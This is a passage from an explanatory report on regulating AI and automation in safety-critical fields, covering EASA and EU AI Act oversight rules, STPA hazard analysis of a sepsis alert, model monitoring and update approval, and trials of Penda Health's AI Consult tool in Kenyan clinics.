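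EASA's substitute is learning assurance, which is evidence that the developers found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new data. Developers must define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and record how they produced each version.

No accepted method exists yet for some of this evidence at the highest levels of criticality. In its 2024 paper, EASA therefore said it would not at first accept level A or B components made with supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. For unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in unlabelled data, EASA would accept only level D. A joint industry standard, which Bezzecchi and colleagues expected in mid-2026, was also to cover only levels C and D.

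The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Its first approvals are for fixed models only. According to Halldale's aviation training article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA takes the same position and expects developers to retrain models offline and introduce each update through a controlled process. Test results apply only to the version tested, so they lose their value once a model has changed itself. But a fixed model can also become less accurate if its surroundings change, for example when a hospital replaces its laboratory equipment, so regulators still need to monitor it in use.

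### Where the European rules stand

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They respond to the AI Act's high-risk requirements and contain general specifications for systems at Levels 1 and 2. The public comment period closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned it for 2026, but it had not appeared when AVweb reported.

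On 3 June 2026 EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper. It adds Level 3 and two more techniques, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning from stored knowledge) (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. The concept paper is guidance that will inform later rules and does not legally bind aircraft makers.

The AI Act's high-risk obligations do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for products under Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, including medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital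 Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed and will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

Older products may be exempt for much longer. If one unit of a system is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, its maker can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could buy a new copy of an old diagnostic network in 2029 with none of the Act's high-risk safeguards. The maker would also have a reason to delay a major improvement, since that would bring the product under the full rules.

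Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the high-risk requirements are excessive and that the Omnibus mostly postponed them. The delay does not help a company whose product is wrongly classified, but the Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which may take some products out of the high-risk category.

Aviation is on a separate schedule because most of the AI Act does not apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. The Omnibus moved machinery to a similar arrangement.

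### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. These measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The system must enable the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate, to:

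- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for signs of malfunction
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. For AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

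Most of Article 14's requirements concern what overseers should be able to do, and it sets no minimum for how many errors they should catch. A provider could describe automation bias in the manual and add an override button without ever testing whether typical users notice the system's mistakes. The trial of physicians with AI training showed that awareness alone does not prevent automation bias, and an override does not help overseers who have no time to use it.

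The missing technical standards could make the article more demanding. For example, they could require providers to test typical users on cases that include the system's known errors, and to publish the share of these errors that users catch with and without the system's advice.

EASA's 2026 paper comes closer to this, noting that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It advises authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It also suggests that an AI tool may need no approval of its own if people fully and independently verify its output. Many reviews would not meet that condition, because a checker who sees the AI's answer first is rarely independent of it, as the breast-screening and dose-checking examples showed.

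Level 3 systems are harder to reconcile with Article 14, which refers to oversight by "natural persons". *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an anonymous essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, reports that EASA is considering "delegated oversight", in which an independent technical system does the monitoring instead of a human. The essay describes this as a way to satisfy Article 14. But the arrangement meets the article's wording only if a person, perhaps on the ground, can still understand what is happening and step in.

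### Arguments for and against levels

Levels let regulators concentrate effort where harm is most likely or most serious. A team that had to meet all 71 DO-178C objectives for a reading light would have less time for the flight controls. Levels also apply to conventional automation, which a rule about AI would not cover. The Air France 447 crash, the Patriot shootdowns and the Therac-25 radiation overdoses involved no machine learning.

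Levels also tend to last. The airborne software standard has used levels A to E since 1992, through several generations of programming. EASA, by contrast, published guidance on machine learning in 2021, extended it in 2024 and proposed another extension in 2026. But EASA also changed its authority levels over the same period, dividing Level 2 in 2024 and later adding Level 0. Severity classes seem to last longer than authority levels, probably because a crash is equally serious whatever caused it, while the ways people share work with machines keep changing.

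The drawback is that someone has to classify each use, and that person may have a stake in the result. Kairós Aeroespacial, which makes an AI system that helps crews compare options, told AVweb that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". That description, which may well be accurate, would put the system at Level 1. But an official level describes the intended division of work, which can differ from what people do, as it did with Patriot's crews. A crew that accepted every suggestion from a Level 1 system would give it most of the authority of a higher level.

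Authority levels may also do little to distinguish between the systems that reach the market soon. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA did not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035. If that forecast holds, almost everything EASA approves for the next several years will be Level 1 or below, whether it helps a crew avoid a collision or plan a fuel stop.

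The EU's severity rules leave room for a different kind of dispute, over what counts as a safety component. Under the Omnibus, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose, as stated by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The EU regulation's recitals, which explain how to read it, exclude systems intended only for user assistance, service efficiency or convenience. As a partial safeguard, a part also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people, whatever its stated purpose. A provider who relied only on the recitals could overlook this second test.

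### Arguments for and against technology rules

A technology rule can address weaknesses that inspectors already know about. The Omnibus lists several for AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack. An inspector who applied only the tests for conventional software could approve a neural network that had full test coverage but was trained on badly unrepresentative data.

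Rules that set safeguards by technology go out of date when developers adopt new techniques, and their boundaries are hard to draw. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a slide presentation by the agency's David Waller (2025), defines AI as technology that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. The agency's definition includes expert systems, which reason from a store of knowledge. It excludes a conventional program with a thousand hand-written rules, though a pilot may find that program just as hard to understand as an expert system with a thousand stored facts. People usually describe the AI Act as risk-based, but it also excludes systems made only of hand-written rules, even dangerous ones.

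Strict technology rules can also keep a safer product off the market. If a neural network would find more septic patients than a simple formula but costs far more to approve, a hospital may end up with the formula. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI should meet the same standards as any other aviation system and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Applied strictly, the objection to black boxes would exclude most neural networks from that work, however well they performed. Requiring "the same standards" would have much the same effect if it meant tracing every output to a written requirement, but if it meant an equal level of safety, developers could use different evidence to show they met it.

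### Two sepsis alarms and a cleaning schedule

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two products that help nurses decide when to call a doctor to a patient who may have sepsis. One is a fixed-rule alarm that adds up points for abnormal heart rate, breathing, temperature and blood pressure, and alerts the nurse at a set total. The other is a neural network trained on past patients' records. With either product, the nurse decides whether to call.

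The hospital then finds another use for the network. Patients with low scores tend to go home soon, so software can use the scores to predict which beds will be free and book the cleaners automatically. If the regulator had only one trigger, the three uses would face these safeguards:

| Use | Severity only | Authority only | Technique only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule sepsis alarm | Strict | Light | Light |
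| Neural-network sepsis alarm | Strict | Light | Strict |
| Same network, booking cleaners | Light | Strict | Strict |

Setting safeguards by authority alone gives the worst result, because the automatic cleaning schedule would need more scrutiny than either alarm. Setting them by technique alone accounts for the network's particular weaknesses but also burdens the cleaning schedule with safeguards. Severity alone is a sensible basis for sorting the uses, but it treats the two alarms as equivalent even though they can fail in very different ways.

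Some heart drugs slow the pulse, so the fixed-rule alarm may miss septic patients who take them. Anyone who reads the rule can foresee this, and the hospital can tell nurses to check those patients by hand. The network's gaps are harder to find. It may have learned, for example, that a doctor's order for a blood culture is a strong sign of sepsis. It would then look accurate on old records, because doctors order the test when they already suspect an infection. But on the ward it would miss the patients whose infection nobody suspects, and they need the alarm most.

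Suppose each alarm catches 80 of 100 septic patients. Nurses know which patients the fixed-rule alarm tends to miss and check them separately, overlooking 10% of the remaining 20, so two patients go untreated. With the network, nurses do not know which patients it tends to miss. If they would miss 30% of such patients without an alarm, and the network's silence affects them at THERP's high level of dependence, they miss 65%, so 13 patients go untreated. The two products have the same severity class, authority and measured accuracy, but the network leaves more than six times as many patients untreated.

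These numbers are invented, and different ones could easily favour the network. If it caught 95 patients instead of 80, the nurses would miss about three of the remaining five, nearly matching the fixed-rule alarm. The fixed-rule alarm would also lose its advantage if nobody had told the nurses about the heart drugs. A regulator therefore has no general reason to prefer the older technique, but needs different evidence for each. To assess the fixed-rule alarm, the regulator needs to check the code and the medical basis of the point totals. Assessing the network requires testing it on other hospitals' patients, examining results separately for patients whom doctors did not suspect, and watching for changes after installation.

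EU law handles this example fairly well. Both alarms would probably need outside assessment as medical devices, and the network would also come under the AI Act's high-risk rules from August 2028. Neither requirement would apply to the cleaning schedule. But managers might start using the same predictions to decide how many nurses each ward gets at night, and a wrong prediction could then leave a ward of very ill patients short of staff. The product might still be outside the high-risk category, because software that forecasts staffing needs is not normally a medical device and does not obviously fit any of the listed uses. Administrative tools can put patients at a disadvantage, as the US model that selected people for extra care did.

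### Level for the amount, technology for the kind

The hospital example supports a combined rule in which the level determines how much assurance a system needs and the technology determines what kind. Regulators are already starting to combine the two. EASA told Halldale that it classifies AI by authority and adjusts the requirements to the safety impact, while learning assurance specifies the evidence for machine learning. Under the Omnibus, the bodies that assess high-risk products will have separate codes for the product types and the AI techniques they are competent to assess, so that a body with experience of X-ray machines cannot assume it is qualified to judge a neural network.

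In a small real-world test, Collins replaced a slow conventional calculation in its altitude tool with a neural network. The FAA accepted extra evidence about the training data, the operating conditions and the network's performance. It did not reduce the level of assurance just because the network was one part of a larger system. However, the tool is at level D, where this approach is easiest to try because DO-178C does not require coverage tests. The agreement shows that a regulator can approve a network for a minor function, but it does not establish what could replace coverage tests in a critical one.

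At levels A and B, the division between amount and kind no longer holds, because under EASA's limits on machine learning the technique also determines how critical a function may be. The limits are reasonable while nobody can produce the necessary evidence, and EASA has said it will reconsider them as experience grows. It should do so separately for each technique, because better evidence about supervised learning would not show that unsupervised learning is ready.

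Regulators also disagree about what kind of evidence matters. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft industry standard puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on how the finished model behaves. The FAA wants measurements such as the expected error and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. An inspector would need both kinds of evidence for the sepsis network. Slightly changing a patient's blood pressure reading might reveal an unstable score, but only examining where the data came from would reveal that the network depends on doctors' suspicions.

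Severity may also be too narrow a measure of how much assurance a system needs. Safety assessments normally consider what happens when a system fails and don't count the accidents it prevents. The anonymous essay on Proposed Issue 03 reports that EASA is considering a "net safety benefit", under which a system that makes operations safer overall could drop one assurance level, though not for the most catastrophic failures. The idea is sound in principle, since people can die while a good collision warning system is delayed. But applying it requires estimating how many accidents the system prevents that pilots would not have prevented themselves, and the industry has little data on pilots' routine successes. Until it has more, a manufacturer's estimate of the benefit deserves considerable doubt.

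### What the combined rule still omits

The work around a system can become much more dangerous without changing the system's class. When Uber cut the operators in each car from two to one, the possible harm, the software's authority and its technique stayed the same, so a rule based on all three would not have prompted a new review. In Rasmussen's organisational model, company managers make such decisions, several steps away from the product that an inspector examines.

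The same network can also create very different workloads. In the earlier example of an AI monitoring 10,000 patients, 1% were ill and only about 15% of the 585 alerts were true. In a group of the same size where 20% are ill, the same AI would produce 2,200 alerts, of which 1,800 (82%) would be true. Nurses caring for the first group would learn to doubt the alerts, while nurses caring for the second would have good reason to trust them but would need to answer nearly four times as many. If a hospital assigned the same number of nurses to each group, responses would probably be slow in both, because of distrust in the first and workload in the second.

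Training requirements partly fill this gap, but the EU has loosened one of them. The AI Act originally required providers and organisations using AI to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the Omnibus, they have only had to take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This sensibly reduces the burden on small companies with harmless products. The more specific duty to appoint competent overseers will matter more for a hospital with a sepsis network, but it does not begin until the high-risk rules apply, and it does not limit how many patients or alerts one overseer may handle.

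Aviation regulators certify an airliner only after the manufacturer shows that its minimum crew can operate it safely, taking account of each member's workload. A medical regulator could approve a sepsis network for a maximum number of alerts per nurse per shift, and require a new review before a hospital exceeded it. That limit would have to come from trials on working wards, including night shifts, because regulators cannot infer from the network's class and design how many alerts a tired nurse can check properly. A similar review requirement for Uber's test cars would have required the company to justify removing the second operator before it did so.

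## Adjusting a system before an accident

Proactive adjustment means changing a system in response to signs of risk, before harm occurs. A rule that made Uber justify removing its second operator would be an example. People make such changes on two timescales. During an operation, a person or machine has seconds or minutes to act on an early sign of error, as when a co-pilot calls out a falling airspeed or software flags a dose before the nurse gives it. Over months, an organisation can change the design, staffing or operating limits so that the sign appears less often.

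Quick corrections usually depend on the slower work of adjusting the system beforehand. A warning about a dose is useless if managers have left the nurse no time to read it. Managers who never count the warnings will not learn that one ward gets ten times as many as the others.

### A hazard analysis of a sepsis alert

Before a hospital switches on a new AI system, it has no local record of the system's warnings or accidents, so analysts have to reason from the design. One method is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which applies STAMP, Nancy Leveson's model of accidents as failures of control. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps. The example here applies them to an invented hospital where a neural network monitors adult patients' records for sepsis and alerts a nurse, who decides whether to call a doctor.

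The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss is anything the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, in this case a patient's death or injury. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. The handbook warns against listing a broken part or a distracted person as a hazard, because these are causes, and naming them too early makes other causes easy to overlook. The hospital has three hazards:

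- A patient with sepsis goes untreated past the hospital's time limit.
- A patient without sepsis receives treatment for it.
- Staff who are answering alerts leave another urgent patient waiting.

Analysts form a safety constraint by reversing a hazard. The first hazard becomes the constraint that every patient with sepsis must receive treatment within the time limit, whether or not the network sends an alert.

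In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls whom and what feedback each controller receives. Managers set the alert threshold and the number of nurses, and should receive reports on false alerts and missed patients. The network receives vital signs and laboratory results and sends alerts to the nurse. The nurse examines the patient and calls the doctor, who orders treatment.

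These roles can change without any change to the software. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to a Dutch system being developed to predict sepsis in premature babies. They point out that if a hospital requires doctors to use such a system, the system begins to control their decisions, even though its official role is to support them. A rule that nurses must call a doctor after every alert would have the same effect in the invented hospital.

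The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, including missing and badly timed ones, and the fourth is to work out why each one might happen. The table gives some results for the invented hospital.

| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The network sends no alert for a patient with sepsis | It relies on doctors' orders for blood cultures, and no doctor has ordered one | Nurses keep checking patients without alerts on a fixed schedule |
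| The doctor treats a patient for sepsis after a false alert | The patient's pulse is fast because of recent surgery | The doctor examines the patient before ordering treatment |
| The alert arrives hours late | The laboratory uploads its results in batches | Results reach the network within a set time, and the screen shows their age |
| The alert disappears before anyone has seen the patient | The software clears it after one normal reading | Only a member of staff can clear an alert |
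| The nurse does not call the doctor after a correct alert | The nurse thinks a colleague has already called | An unanswered alert goes to a second person |
| Managers raise the alert threshold too far | They receive figures on false alerts but none on missed patients | Managers see both figures before they change the threshold |

Several of these causes are false beliefs about the state of the patient or the ward. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the same problem in a spacecraft with conventional software. Vibration from the unfolding legs produced a touchdown signal, so the computer treated the craft as landed and switched off the thrusters in mid-air. More computing power would not have helped, because the feedback was wrong.

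The analysis does not show how likely the problem in each row is, so managers cannot tell from the table alone which to fix first. The constraints can also create hazards, so the analysts have to repeat the analysis with the constraints in place. For example, sending unanswered alerts to the only doctor on duty may interrupt the treatment of a more seriously ill patient.

Rismani and colleagues found that the four steps of STPA worked for three very different AI systems with some changes, including more attention to retraining and wider use that outpace the existing safeguards. The study did not test whether STPA finds more hazards than other methods or makes patients safer.

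### Safety management on ordinary flights

A hazard analysis goes out of date as people change how they work. Airlines keep theirs current through a safety management system, which international standards require. Under this system, named managers are responsible for finding hazards, choosing controls, checking that the controls work, and training staff. Suppose several pilots report that two waypoints have confusingly similar names. An analyst rates how likely a mix-up is and how bad it could be, and a manager arranges for one of the waypoints to be renamed. A few months later, someone checks whether the new name has stopped the mix-ups.

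Managers can discourage reports without meaning to. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for having no accidents can encourage them to stop reporting. Airlines therefore also collect information that does not depend on reports.

Airlines can find problems before an accident by routinely reviewing flight data. Onboard recorders store many measurements from every flight, and conventional software flags those outside set limits, such as excessive speed on approach. Analysts then look for patterns across flights. If 3% of approaches to one runway are too fast, compared with 0.5% elsewhere, and many different crews are involved, the cause is probably something about that approach. The airline might find that controllers keep aircraft high until late, and ask them to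 allow an earlier descent. The recordings don't show what the crew noticed or why they acted as they did.

Airlines use line operations safety audits, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on normal flights. The psychologist Robert Helmreich and his colleagues at the University of Texas developed these audits with airlines in the 1990s. Crews agree to take part, and the observers don't record crew members' names. Anonymity matters because people act differently when a record could count against them. At the National Academies workshop, Tara Behrend of Michigan State University described surgical trainees who performed unnaturally because they feared that an AI-based training system would record their mistakes.

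The observers use a framework called threat and error management. A threat is something outside the crew's control that makes the flight harder, such as a storm or a late change of runway, while an error is a mistake by the crew. If the crew handle either badly, the aircraft may end up in an undesired state, such as flying at the wrong altitude, from which they can still recover. Observers record each of these stages, which provides some of the information about successful work that NASA's researchers found to be missing. However, they cover only a sample of flights, and the crews know they are being watched.

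Crews use the same framework during the flight. Before an approach, they name the threats they expect and agree how to deal with them. A crew with an AI route planner might note that a taxiway closed that morning and agree that one of them will check every suggested route against the closure notice. The effect of these programmes on accidents is hard to isolate because airlines adopted them while aircraft, warning systems and training were also improving.

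### Monitoring a model and approving its updates

A hospital can monitor its AI in a similar way. The quickest check is to compare incoming data with the training data. If the ward starts taking older patients, for example, software can detect the change within days. But this check does not show whether the predictions have become worse. For that, the hospital must establish which patients really had sepsis, including those who never triggered an alert, and this can take weeks of reading records. Even then, a useful alert may look false because early antibiotics stopped the infection before any test confirmed it.

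Small patient numbers also make a decline hard to detect. In a hospital with 25 septic patients a month, an alert that catches 80% of them on average could catch anywhere from about 64% to 96% in a given month by chance. If its true performance fell to 70%, the hospital could not be sure of the decline for several months. Hospitals using the same model could detect it sooner by combining their figures, as long as the average did not obscure a problem at one of them.

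A system should be checked again when it moves to a new setting. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told the National Academies workshop that people often overlook AI maintenance as a risk. She gave the example of Cruise, which expanded its self-driving car service to San Francisco without training the cars enough on articulated buses. A hospital can reduce this risk by first running a model in shadow mode, in which the software records the alerts it would have sent but doesn't show them to anyone.

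If monitoring reveals a problem, the maker has to update the model, and waiting for a regulator to review each update can leave a worse version in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can therefore approve specified updates in advance under a 2022 law. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

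A plan for a sepsis alert might let the maker retrain the network on records from new hospitals and release the update without another application, but only if the new version catches at least as many septic patients as the old one in a fixed set of test cases and raises no more false alerts. Extending the alert to children would normally need a separate review. Such a plan gives makers less reason to postpone improvements than the European exemption for older products does.

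An updated model can pass every planned test and still make a ward less safe. Suppose the old version detects 80 of 100 septic patients, and the nurses have learned which kind it misses, so they overlook only two of the other 20. The new version detects 90 but misses a different kind of patient. If the nurses overlook six of those ten, three times as many patients go untreated, even though the model detects more. Makers should therefore tell users which patients the new version tends to miss, as well as its overall score, and hospitals should watch the ward's results closely after each update.

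### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a clinician with three years of academic training and a year's internship. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that newer models have since surpassed, to check the officer's notes for problems while the patient is still there. A green tick means the software found no concerns. A yellow bell offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. The officer must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing, but still decides what to do.

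Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which the tool worked as intended. A clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow box with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent him home.

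Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested the tool in nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly chose about half of the clinicians to use it, and for the others the software ran in shadow mode, with its output hidden. 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows the results for the main period, which followed a month for clinicians to get used to the tool.

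| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits for each one with an error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The reduction is worthwhile if it is real, but most of the errors remained. When two of the doctors judged the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only moderately better than chance.

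The tool achieved little until Penda's managers changed how people used it. In the first month, treatment errors were 4.3% lower among clinicians with the tool than among those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool also left nearly as many red alerts unresolved as the comparison group, for whom the software ran in shadow mode. Alerts arrived slowly because many clinicians were using the system at once. Penda made the software faster, appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues, and showed clinicians how their handling of red alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert then fell to about 20%, compared with 40% in the comparison group.

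Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues see this as evidence that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid a red alert, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

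Patients did not clearly benefit from the tool. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had it were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call. Patients' apparent satisfaction was also a misleading sign of good care. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones, presumably because they had got what they wanted.

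Penda reviewed one death in each group. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the software had produced several red alerts, hidden from the clinician. In the other group, an infant with low oxygen died although the software had recommended oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw that advice, because the display was still unreliable. Korom and colleagues describe both deaths as potentially preventable, which is easier to judge in hindsight. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

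### Whether better notes mean healthier patients

A randomised trial followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Within 14 days, treatment failures, such as death or unresolved symptoms, occurred in 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the control group.

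The unadjusted rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction probably changed because the AI group was unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients were in the AI group, and at another only 90 of 675 were. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but doesn't mention the unadjusted result.

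The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one. Agweyu and colleagues estimated a plausible range of effects from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the tool, which would have reduced the difference between the groups.

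As in the earlier study, reviewers preferred the notes of clinicians with AI and were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. A study in Nigeria gives a reason to doubt how much such ratings mean. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked health workers at two clinics to write a care plan, read a language model's feedback and revise the plan if they wished. A doctor at the clinic then examined the same patient and compared the two plans without knowing which was which.

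The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and found the feedback helpful. University doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. After the feedback, the health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They did not detect significantly more illness.

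Someone who reads only the notes cannot see a symptom that the health worker missed or left out, and neither can the AI. The health workers followed about a third of the AI's advice, and were only slightly more likely than chance to choose the recommendations that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. The doctors' own plans may have been wrong, and the workers would normally have referred many of these patients. Even so, some of the improvement in Kenya was probably better documentation, though nobody yet knows how much.

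The tool can also introduce errors. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda was using an earlier version of the tool. They found harmful advice in 115 encounters, and in 67 of these it reached the final notes. In 118 encounters, the clinician's revisions fully removed a risk in the original notes. The tool seems to have removed more risks than it added, though these counts don't measure how serious the risks were.

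Penda's own audit of that version had found no unsafe advice in 100 cases. If 7.8% of encounters really contained harmful advice, an audit of 100 cases would find none only about once in 3,000 tries, so the two sets of reviewers probably used different standards. A hospital that relies on its own staff to audit a tool it has already adopted should ask outsiders to check a sample.

### The surgical checklist

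Preventive measures that involve no AI can have equally uncertain effects. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. The surgical team goes through them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room.

Alex Haynes and colleagues tested a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals around the world and reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009. Deaths fell from 1.5% of 3,733 patients before the checklist to 0.8% of 3,955 afterwards, and major complications fell from 11% to 7%. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues reported in the same journal on checklist use in 101 Ontario hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The adjusted death rate within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that was not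 statistically significant, and complications barely changed.

The Ontario result is consistent with the checklist having a small benefit. Its confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which rules out anything like the halving in the eight hospitals. If the observed fall was real, the checklist prevented about 60 deaths per 100,000 operations, enough to justify the few minutes it takes.

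Several things could explain the difference. The eight hospitals had volunteered for a study, trained their teams and knew that researchers were watching. Some were in poorer countries, where more patients died after surgery, leaving more room for improvement. Neither study had a control group of hospitals without the checklist, so other changes could have affected both results. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but a completed form does not show that the surgeon stopped to listen. Penda's first month with AI Consult suggests that people can also have a software tool without yet acting on it.

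### The costs of acting early

A preventive measure adds work every day, including days when nothing would have gone wrong. In the first AI Consult study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. At that difference, a clinician with 30 patients a day would need more than an hour and a half extra. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may shrink as people get used to the tool. Njeri, who said she found about half of the recommendations helpful, still had to spend time reading the others.

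In Penda's early tests, the software raised a red alert whenever the patient's history lacked details that a thorough clinician would ask for. These alerts were often reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinics' work too much, so Penda set a more lenient threshold. Penda accepted some gaps in the notes so that clinicians would keep paying attention to the serious alerts.

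Adjustments can also create new errors. Engineers testing one version of AI Consult found that acknowledging a red alert made the software check the next section before the clinician had finished writing it, which produced another red alert. They also added the green tick because clinicians without it waited in case a warning appeared. But the doctors who rated the notes found treatment errors in about a third of visits that ended with a green result for treatment. A clinician who takes the tick as approval could stop looking for such errors, but the study did not measure whether this happened.

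*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes a similar problem with explanations, which can overload people if they are long and lead them to accept the AI's advice too readily. The paper is a review and does not measure how often this happens. Banks gave the example of a call centre that automated its simple calls to save time. The staff were left with one difficult call after another, and their stress increased because they no longer had easy calls to give them a rest. Few hazard analyses of the software would have listed the loss of easy calls as a danger.

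The benefits of adjusting a system before an accident are harder to see than the costs, because nobody can identify the accidents that were prevented. As Leveson warns, a long run without accidents also makes people overconfident, so a successful safeguard can look unnecessary. A manager at Uber who wanted to keep the second operator could not have identified a pedestrian that operator had saved, but the extra salary would have appeared in every budget.

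Records of smaller events would have made the case easier to argue. Uber could have counted how often the second operator noticed a hazard first and how often they told a distracted colleague to look up. A clinic using AI Consult could have a second doctor examine a random sample of patients, as the researchers in Nigeria did, and compare the findings with the clinician's plan. Managers would do best to choose such measures, and the result that would lead them to change or remove the safeguard, before it starts, because afterwards they will be tempted to pick figures that support the decision they already prefer.

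## Correcting a system after an accident, and how the two approaches compare

Managers can adjust a system in advance only for problems that somebody has thought of or measured. Reactive correction, a change made in response to an error, incident or accident, has to deal with the rest. Someone must notice the failure and report it, investigators must work out why it happened, and the organisation must change something and check that the change worked. If the report is poor, the investigation and the changes based on it can go wrong too.

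### How a warning gets lost

On 28 October 2018, the crew of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia struggled with the aircraft because a system called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) kept lowering its nose. MCAS is conventional flight-control software, not AI. It moves part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicates that the wings are meeting the air at too steep an angle. This aircraft's replacement sensor was wrong by 21 degrees. The crew cut power to the motor that moves that part of the tail, reportedly on the advice of an off-duty pilot, and landed safely.

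Indonesia's accident investigators found that the crew's entry in the maintenance log left out the continuous stall warning and the step that had saved them. Mechanics worked on the faults the entry mentioned. The next morning the same aircraft took off with another crew and crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

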